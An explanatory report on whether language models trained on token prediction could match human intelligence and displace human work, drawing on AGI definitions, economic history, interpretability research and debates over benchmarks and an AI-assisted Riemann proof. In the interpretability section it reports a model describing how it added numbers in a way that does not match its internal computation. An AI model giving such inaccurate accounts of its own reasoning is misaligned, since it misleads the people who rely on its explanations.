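# Human-level AI, token prediction and the economic relevance of people

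## The claim and the terms it depends on

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea of a machine that can do whatever a person can do by thinking. People have come to take the idea seriously mostly because of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its rivals. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts during training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of text, which is a word or a piece of a word. They then train it further to give useful answers and carry out tasks such as writing software. Running the model takes computing capacity, or compute, which engineers measure in operations per second.

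If machines came to match people, would people still have work that anyone would pay for? One common view is that they would not, that today's machines are nowhere near that point, and that jobs would be the lesser worry anyway. Spelled out, the view is a chain of four claims:

1. Today's systems only predict tokens, and so do not match human intelligence.
2. An AI that did match human intelligence could do any work that a person does.
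3. People would then have no economic role.
4. That loss would be secondary, because an AI able to do whatever its principals want raises larger questions. (A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts, such as a company, a government or a private user.)

This argument combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. A test of reasoning ability has little bearing on what a customer will pay for, and an economic model cannot show whether a government with obedient machines would behave well.

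Take a firm that has to choose between a human accountant and an AI. Suppose the view is right about today's systems, and the model on offer falls well short of the accountant's general intelligence. A later model might equal the accountant at every mental task and still be unable to walk through the warehouse and count the stock, or to sign an audit that the law reserves for a licensed person. So the claim about today's systems can be true and the claim about "any work" false. (The shortcomings of today's systems don't protect the accountant either. If most of the job is sorting invoices and filling in tax forms, a system far short of human intelligence may be all the firm needs.)

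Even if the AI can do the whole job, including the stock count and the signature, the firm may still hire the accountant, because the AI's computing time may be worth more elsewhere. Suppose the AI needs one hour on a bank of computers to do books that take the accountant ten hours, and the same hour of compute would earn $1,000 designing drugs, which the accountant can't do at all. Using the AI for the books then costs $1,000 in lost drug design, so the accountant is the better deal at anything under $100 an hour. Economists call this comparative advantage: the accountant gives up less by doing the books, even though the AI is better at everything. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. If compute becomes so plentiful that an extra hour of it earns only $20, the most the firm will pay the accountant drops to $2 an hour.

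Finally, if the accountant and everyone else lose their jobs, that loss is probably not secondary for someone who owns no shares and has no other income. The firm also no longer has an employee who could refuse to falsify the accounts, and an AI that does whatever its principal wants will not refuse. In that case the lost job is part of the larger question about power, and it makes little sense to rank one below the other.

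### What counts as human-level

People sometimes take "matching human intelligence" to imply that the machine would be sentient, meaning that it could have experiences that feel good or bad. The accountant is sentient, and people disagree about whether an AI could be. Sentience is different from the ability to keep accounts, and both are separate from the question of who gives the orders.

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of it fall roughly into two groups, one based on mental abilities and the other on work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is in the first group and defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities equal those of a well-educated adult in breadth and depth. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence in psychology, to identify ten abilities, such as on-the-spot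 reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each counts for a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in work at Google DeepMind, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose measuring AI systems against people on each.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI more loosely, as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. That is a large gap for anyone asking about jobs, since nurses, cooks and plumbers all work with their bodies, though it may be a quibble about the meaning of "intelligence".

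The economic definitions of AGI start from the work itself. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because of the word "most", a system could meet this standard and leave a third of paid work to people. The economist Pascual Restrepo uses a stricter test, under which AGI arrives once people know how to automate all work with a finite amount of compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because audiences pay to watch a human being struggle and win. They suggest a looser test, under which AI need only take over enough tasks for the economy to grow without limit, so AGI could arrive with plenty of people still at work. They also point out that a finite amount of compute may still be unaffordable, and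 that many tasks would currently cost far more to do with AI than with a person.

The open question depends on which family of definitions is used. If AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work, the second claim in the chain is true by definition, and the question is whether anyone will ever build it. If AGI means a mind like a well-educated adult's, the claim is a prediction that could be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition is of the second kind, write that their score does not directly predict automation. They reserve the name "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labor obsolete. People who argue from "as clever as a person" to "no jobs" have usually switched from one definition to the other along the way.

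*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much can depend on the definition of AGI. The paper examines the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests this claim against five finer-grained families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passes only under the family based on task performance. It fails under three others, including those based on a human-like profile of abilities and on how efficiently a system learns something new. Under the economic family the claim can't be judged, because that would take evidence that AI is replacing labor, which test scores don't provide. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, the point about the economic family seems right, since even an excellent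 exam result can't show that a firm no longer needs its accountant.

Money has also depended on the definition of AGI. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies had considered a threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has also earned billions without being generally intelligent.

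From here on, except when discussing an author's own definition, this report uses AGI to mean AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. This is the strongest form of the economic definition, and the most useful one for examining people's economic role. It covers only ability, not whether such an AI would be cheaper than a person or whether customers would want it.

### What it would mean to have no economic role

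People are economically relevant if they have work that others will pay for. The obvious measure is employment, the number or share of people with paid jobs. A second measure is what the work earns. This includes the wage, best judged by what it can buy, and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of machines, land, buildings and companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, says the labor share has been around 60% over a very long period. Some economists think it has slipped in the past 20 or 30 years, but Imas cites work suggesting that the fall disappears when the accounting rules are held constant.

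Wages can rise while the labor share of income falls. If AI raises an economy's total income from 100 to 1,000 and workers' income from 60 to 120, their pay doubles but their share drops from 60% to 12%. Whether that counts as losing relevance depends on whether one cares more about what people can buy or about their share of the economy.

Bargaining power is harder to measure. Workers have it when their employer needs them, because the employer then has to listen when they ask for more money, threaten to leave or refuse an order. Someone a rich owner employs out of kindness may have a job and a decent wage but no bargaining power.

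The British cotton trade of the early 1800s shows that counting jobs alone can mislead, because employment can grow while pay falls. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) trace what happened to handloom weavers, who mostly worked at home, as factories began to install power looms. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of weavers rose from about 184,000 to 240,000, while their weekly pay fell from some 240 old pence to 99, a drop of more than half after adjusting for prices. The weavers could do little about it, since they had no legal right to bargain collectively and fewer than one man in ten could vote.

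Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse largely to the power loom. Going by their own figures, though, the loom apparently can't have been the only cause, at least in the early years. In 1813 Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers, and pay had already been falling. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so some of the damage probably came from too many people entering the trade.

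American telephone operators are a milder case. Imas told Patel that automatic exchanges replaced them from about 1920 to 1940, and that the operators mostly found other work at lower pay.

### Ricardo on machinery

The weavers' troubles may have helped change the mind of the economist David Ricardo, who entered Parliament in 1819. He had believed that labor-saving machines were good for every class, including workers. In 1821 he added a chapter to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to take this back. In the chapter's example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages each year. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, enough to cover the next year's wages and leave £2,000 in profit. One year the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine instead, so the year's output is a machine worth £7,500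 and only £7,500 worth of goods. The capitalist is as rich as before and still takes £2,000 in profit, but only £5,500 is left for wages, down from £13,000, so more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

Ricardo then made the third claim of the chain almost word for word in a letter of June 30, 1821 to the economist J. R. McCulloch (*The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*). He wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labor does, "there would be no demand for labour", and that only those who could buy or hire a machine would be entitled to consume anything.

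Ricardo was right about the jobs of his own day. As Imas told Patel, machines took over the work that earned people money in 1820, yet the employment rate for Americans of prime working age in 2026 is the highest it has been since its peak in 2000. Machine-made goods became cheap, and people spent much of the money they had left over on services that other people supplied. Imas says that Ricardo failed to consider new jobs, which is a little unfair. In his chapter on machinery, Ricardo allowed that savings from higher profits would in time pay for more hiring, and that farm workers displaced by horses might find work in manufacturing or as servants. But workers could wait a long time to benefit. Acemoglu and Johnson think that real wages across the British economy stayed roughly flat into the 1820s and probably did not start rising until the 1830s. Ricardo also had a reason for comfort that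 has held ever since, which is that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", nor made without their labor. Trammell observed in the same interview that even in American computer and electronics production, capital earns only about half of the income across the whole supply chain, and people's work earns the rest. AGI is the case in which machines no longer need human help, so two centuries of high employment are weaker evidence against Ricardo's letter than they seem.

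## What predicting tokens does and does not limit

Ricardo's letter was about machines that can do all the work. The first claim in the chain is that today's AI is far from that because it only predicts tokens. Token prediction was a fair description of how developers trained language models in 2020, but it leaves out much of how they train them now.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

Training starts with a stage that developers call pretraining. The model reads the beginning of a text that somebody wrote and gives every possible next token a probability. The computer then looks up the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A probability of 0.25 on the right token costs 2 bits, a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 6.6 bits. The loss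 on a passage of n tokens is the sum:

L = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ)

The computer shifts each of the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a model with a low loss gives a high probability to the passage as a whole. This is harder than the phrase "guess the next word" suggests. Suppose the passage is a company's ledger and the last token is the total. A model can lower its loss on that token a little by learning which numbers are common in ledgers, but it has to add up the entries to get the loss close to zero on ledgers it has never seen.

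A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. The journalist Kelsey Piper tested GPT-2, an early and very weak OpenAI model, for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented details about a politician who "was elected to Congress in 1887", instead of giving the answer, Rutherford B. Hayes. It did this because, in ordinary text, a phrase like hers usually leads into more about the person.

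Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good replies, and then use reinforcement learning, which has no text to imitate. The model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution is scored, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring ones more likely. At first, the scores came mostly from people's preferences. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes a shift toward automatic checks on tasks with clear right answers, such as code and mathematical proofs. If one solution in four passes the check, the average score is 0.25, and training pushes it toward 1. A solution that nobody has written before can get full marks. The model still gives each token a probability, but that number now reflects which choices led to high scores in training and no longer estimates what a person would have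 written next.

One of Piper's readers argued in the comments that a model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, because the later training only shifts its probabilities and nearly all its information comes from pretraining. The model does still output one token at a time, and the reader is probably right about where its facts come from. But pretraining also only shifts probabilities, so this doesn't show that the later training is superficial. Piper overstates the opposite case when she credits the later stages with almost all of the intelligent behavior. Transformer is more accurate in saying that reinforcement learning refines how models reason over what they learned from text.

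Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out the commands it writes, so it can act on a computer by producing tokens. To check a firm's accounts, the model might write a command to open the bank statement. The program opens it and adds the contents to the text the model is reading, and the model uses that text to write its next command. It can also save notes in a file and read them back the next day, which serves as a crude memory. Piper asked the agent Claude Code to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and she had GPT-2 installed within five minutes. In another tab, the same agent was rewriting parts of a video game for her. When the game crashed, the agent found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it.

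### The training target and the mechanism

Scott Alexander argues in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses the target that shaped a system with the mechanism that the shaping produced. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about either. Similarly, training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that it works internally by looking up which token tends to follow which.

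Alexander's second comparison is with predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child, for example, learns to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people are next-token predictors at the same level as language models, with sights and sounds as their tokens, yet nobody concludes from this that people don't really think.

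This argument works well as a rebuttal, because you can't infer from a system's training target what it will be unable to do. It is a much weaker reason to expect models to match people, and Alexander grants that neither comparison is exact. Evolution corresponds more closely to the AI company, which designs the learning process, than to the token prediction inside that process. Predictive coding is a better match, but it is still a theory about the brain, and the resemblance depends on that theory being right.

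A child who pushes a cup off a table sees what happens next and can push it again. A model in pretraining predicts text that never reacts to anything the model does. Even when it gives the right word a low probability, it still receives the right word and predicts the next one from there. Engineers call this teacher forcing, and it means that the model never has to build on its own mistakes during pretraining. In reinforcement learning it does, because it has to continue from whatever it wrote.

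### What researchers have found inside the models

The levels argument leaves open what the mechanism is, but researchers can partly check. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a second network to break down the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one thing, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". They could then turn a feature up or down while the model was running and see what changed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the team replaced these with the features for California, the answer became Sacramento, which would not happen if the model had only memorized a link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

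Their experiment on rhyme is the best-known evidence of planning. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. They then activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the couplet where they tried the intervention at each position, it worked only at the line break.

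*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained to predict the next token learned to measure the length of a line. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so the model has to predict when the next token will be a line break. It can't see the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit. The team found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count as a position along a curve in six dimensions. Some of the model's components rotate this curve against a similar one for line width, so that the two line up when the end of the line is near. Deleting the six dimensions seriously impaired only the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the count with a different number changed where the model broke the line.

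These mechanisms needn't resemble human ones. Alexander writes that in both people and AIs, the level above the strange low-level machinery looks like ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one. But when Lindsey and colleagues had the model add 36 and 59 in a single step, it didn't carry anything. One pathway estimated that the sum was around 92, another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one. So an AI accountant's explanation of its figures may not be how it got them, even when the figures are right. (Some of the same addition features were active when the model was filling in a column of costs in a business's accounts, so the method isn't limited to arithmetic exercises.)

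Anthropic's evidence of planning comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers say their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. Even for poems, they found features for planned words only about half the time. Three studies from 2026 looked for planning in models that anyone can download, and their results are not fully consistent.

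In January, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reported implicit planning in all 23 models tested, which had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers changed a model's activity at the end of a poem's first line to push it toward another rhyme. Before the change, one model followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Pushed toward words like "light", it changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme, writing "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

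*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In one test, models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already have planned to write "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 did this reliably, and switching off its features for the planned word made the right article less likely. In a test of rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen could often get the larger models to end on a new rhyme, but the words the models wrote before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. The models had planned a rhyme but mostly weren't building the line around it.

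The third study may explain some of the disagreement. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in the largest model of each of three families, the coming rhyme could be read from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, the second line took up the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, the swap did almost nothing. Those models went back to the last word of the first line whenever they needed the rhyme, rather than using the information at the line break. Maar and colleagues made most of their interventions at that last word, which already carries the sound of the rhyme, so these interventions may be closer to making the model misread the word than to changing its plan. Another of their tests is harder to explain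 this way. When they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, the models still tended to fill in a word with the right rhyme, so the rest of the second line must have been leading to it.

All three studies found stronger signs of planning in larger models, and all the models they tested are much weaker than the best ones of December 2026. The studies also looked at very short plans. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, while an audit requires planning further ahead. When a model needs a long plan, it can write one out, and experiments on hidden planning provide little evidence about how good the written plan will be.

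### Stochastic parrots

The phrase most often used against language models, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means random, since a model draws each token by chance according to its probabilities. The paper argues that people use words to convey something to one another, while a language model strings word forms together according to how they have occurred in its training data. Readers find meaning in the result, it argues, because they are used to text that somebody meant. Much of the paper is about other problems, including the energy that large models consume and the prejudices in text from the web.

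The models of the time were mostly products of pretraining alone, and the description fits Piper's example of GPT-2 answering a question about 1880 with made-up biography fairly well. It fits later systems less well. A model that changes its answer from Austin to Sacramento when researchers swap Texas for California is doing more than stitching phrases together, and reinforcement learning on code rewards programs that run, whether or not they resemble anyone's text. A serious position in the philosophy of language holds that nothing a model writes has meaning in the full human sense, because the model has no intention to communicate. That position doesn't show that a model will get the figures in a tax return wrong, and correct figures are what the client wants.

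### Do errors compound?

A more mathematical objection comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to build a different kind of AI. Let e be the probability that a given token takes the answer off the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With one error per thousand tokens, the probability that a 1,000-token answer is right is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37. For 10,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 22,000. Better training can lower the error rate, but as long as the rate stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong.

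The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun has openly acknowledged at least the independence assumption. The trade news site PPC Land quotes the words "assuming independence of errors" from his slides, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

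Dropping the assumption of a constant error rate does not by itself make a flawless answer more likely. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate at the 5–10% of tokens where an answer can go one way or another, while the rest are easy. But suppose that 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carry all of the risk, at 2% each. The average is still one error per thousand tokens, and the chance of a flawless answer is 0.98^50, or about 36%, roughly the same as with a constant error rate. The chance rises only if the risk at the hard tokens is lower than 2%. At 0.1% each, it is 95%.

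Whether errors are independent matters more. Suppose errors come in clumps, because a model that misreads the question goes on to make ten mistakes in a row. If answers average one error each, only one in ten is flawed. Whether the model can recover from errors matters most. If it makes an error every 1,000 tokens on average and takes 100 tokens to notice and repair it, it is on track about 91% of the time, and this figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer.

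A reliable checker can do even more. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being right and a program rejects all the wrong ones, ten independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Code has tests and mathematics has proof-checking software, so it makes sense that AI has advanced furthest in those fields. Models can solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, as the technology news site The Decoder reports, and in November 2026 an AI proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. Both results are hard to reconcile with a rule that long chains of reasoning must fail. But attempts aren't independent if the model makes the same mistake every time, and in much ordinary work only a person can check the result. For example, no program can certify that an accountant's advice to sell the warehouse was sound. Errors may well accumulate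 in work of that kind, but how quickly they do so has to be measured, because LeCun's formula can't determine it in advance.

### Learning from text and learning from the world

LeCun's other objection is stronger. The Decoder reports his argument that token prediction works for language because a dictionary contains a finite number of words. A model can list every possible next token and give each one a probability. It can't do this for the next second of video, in which every leaf on a tree might move in countless ways and most of the detail is unpredictable and not worth predicting. LeCun wants AI to have a "world model" that would predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form, without such detail. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers language models a dead end and founded his company, AMI Labs, to build world models. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA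 2, an early version of the idea, learned to move objects it had never seen.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), relaying a Korean newspaper's report, adds that he thinks language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. That concession is important for anyone asking about jobs. If LeCun is right, token prediction holds AI back mainly in work like the accountant's walk through the warehouse, and much less in the bookkeeping. (He has underestimated the method before. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says it surprised him that simple prediction works so well for text.)

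Transformer describes mixed evidence on whether a system can learn a world model from tokens alone. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, models learned to give turn-by-turn driving directions in New York almost without error, but the map researchers reconstructed from them was full of impossible streets. Such a model works well until a road closes and it has to find a detour, which a human driver with an accurate mental map can do.

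AI systems can also take far more experience to learn a skill than people do. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while the Transformer article's author passed a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours. Token prediction can't fully explain this difference, because Waymo's system isn't a language model. But language models have a related problem, because their internal numbers stop changing when training ends. After a year at a firm, a human accountant has learned how it works, but an AI accountant still has the same network it had on its first day and relies on its notes. Because of this gap, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

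Nobody knows whether more scale and better note-taking will close these gaps or a new method is needed. Hassabis, whose company is also building world models, has estimated a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Any missing ideas could add to language models rather than replace them.

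## How far current systems match human ability in tests

If today's AI is still missing a big idea, there should be important things it can't do as a result. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, find no such gap and argue that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

### The case that AGI is already here

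Chen and his three co-authors start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They consider it unfair to require perfection or knowledge of every subject, since no person has either, or to require that a system work the way a brain does or surpass the best human minds.

What remains is a standard of evidence with three tiers, which Erika Johnson sets out in a summary for the University of California. At the lowest tier, a system can read, write and converse well enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. The expert tier takes gold-medal performance at an academic olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and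 his co-authors judged in February 2026 that the best models had reached the first two. (In a 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.)

All of this evidence concerns behavior. In a passage in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and his co-authors point out that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", and they want AI to be treated the same way. They also argue that several well-known shortcomings don't count against intelligence. Models rarely act until a user gives them a task, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when consulted. Models have no body, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models need far more examples than a child does to learn, but a chess master who took ten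 years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

These replies may be right about the word "intelligence", but each sets aside something that employers pay for. The reply about bodies also has a flaw, which Daniel Story points out in the comments on the Daily Nous post. The definition was about human cognitive tasks, and some of those involve controlling a body, so it is odd to call that requirement biased toward humans.

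### What a high score is evidence of

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of companies' claims about language models, replied in Nature with two colleagues, Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the case for AGI confuses performance on particular tasks with intelligence. A model trained on questions that closely resemble a test may do much worse on real work that differs only a little. In medical tests, for example, models have kept giving right answers when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't relying on that information.

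Their second argument is that very different processes can produce the same output. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, yet nobody credits them with flexible reasoning. In the example closest to office work, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still answered confidently. An AI accountant with this habit would handle complete ledgers well but would also approve ledgers with missing receipts.

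This is a good reason to distrust narrow tests, but a weaker argument against judging by behavior than Quattrociocchi and his co-authors suggest. One definition of intelligence they favor, from a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, which is also about what a system does. In the experiment with news sources, researchers did find a difference in behavior once they looked at the hard cases. So the real disagreement seems to be about how wide a range of behavior anyone has tested.

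In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to the way Chen and his co-authors treat a person and a model as two black boxes and judge each by its outputs. Vannacci argues that only the person is a black box, because we don't fully know how human minds produce intelligent behavior. Models are known to produce theirs by statistical token prediction, which Vannacci thinks explains what they do without appealing to understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behavior that token prediction can't fully explain.

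I don't think that test can work, and no machine could ever pass it.

Any machine's behavior follows from its mechanism, however capable the machine is. The same is true of brains, so by this standard people would not count as intelligent if neuroscience fully explained the brain. Vannacci also confuses the training method with the mechanism it produced. Researchers could discover that mechanism only by looking inside the models.

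The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a stronger version of the point in the Daily Nous comments. A large enough look-up table could, in principle, hold a good reply to anything a judge might type, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When we infer intelligence from other people's answers, we also rely on knowing that they are built much like us. Maudlin considers this a proper use of evidence, not a bias against machines.

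The part of Maudlin's argument that bears on jobs is about what other abilities we can infer from a test score. Someone who passes an accountancy exam can almost certainly notice that a page of the ledger is missing, or that a client is joking. Examiners don't test for these abilities because nearly everyone who can pass the exam has them. An AI with a better mark may lack them, so someone has to test for them separately.

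### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the strongest evidence on the other side, because there was no answer for a model to memorize. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose that each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to n differs from the number this predicts by no more than ordinary statistical error, roughly √n. Up to one million, the prediction is about 78,630 primes and the true count is 78,498. The gap of about 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. Nobody had been able to prove that the gap stays within this error for every n.

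On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge is a number theorist and Harvard junior fellow who now works at Anthropic, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and came without a conventional paper.

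Lean has had bugs, some of which once let it accept proofs that 0 = 1, so checking the proof took more than one run of the program. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that, given set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

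This makes part of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues out of date. They had played down AI's earlier successes in mathematics as quickly searching and recombining known techniques, sometimes on problems that were open only because few people had tried them, but thousands of people had tried this one. The proof may also be a recombination, since Alpöge describes it as growing out of two quite different ideas, but if so, recombination can do far more than the word implies.

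Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, mainly argues that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports the claim that he guided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude toward the corresponding situation in the full problem. The balance then shifted toward Claude, which Alpöge says "far outpaced me near the finish line".

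One success with a guide doesn't show whether Claude could have done it alone. Confident claims about what AI can't do in mathematics have also often been wrong. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the hypothesis to be resolved around 2035.

If Marcus is right that the proof needed Alpöge, that counts against the claim that AI doesn't need people, but it is weak evidence that people in general will be needed. The work required one person with rare talent. Similarly, a firm could replace twenty accountants with one brilliant accountant and an AI, and it would still employ a human. The proof also relied on Mathlib, which, as Marcus stresses, hundreds or thousands of people had built over several years. But their work is finished and anyone can use it, so it gives them no bargaining power over the next proof. The clearest new work for people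 is understanding the result, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years reconstructing the ideas.

Commentators also disagree about how far the method will spread. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks it should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including the development of better AI. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without changing much else, and says that business and medicine have nothing like Lean. Both consider checking crucial, but they differ over how much valuable work can be checked. Marcus repeats a remark by Jeremy Kahn that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone work out a corporate tax return. A tax return seems a poor example, because much of it consists of sums and written rules. Kahn's other example, negotiating a contract, is much better.

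### Tests built from paid work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It gives a model many tasks that people have also done, fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's result for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These two figures give a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and would be 99% reliable only on tasks of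 about 30 seconds or less. The 30-second figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows why a system that can do two-hour tasks can't necessarily be left alone for two hours.

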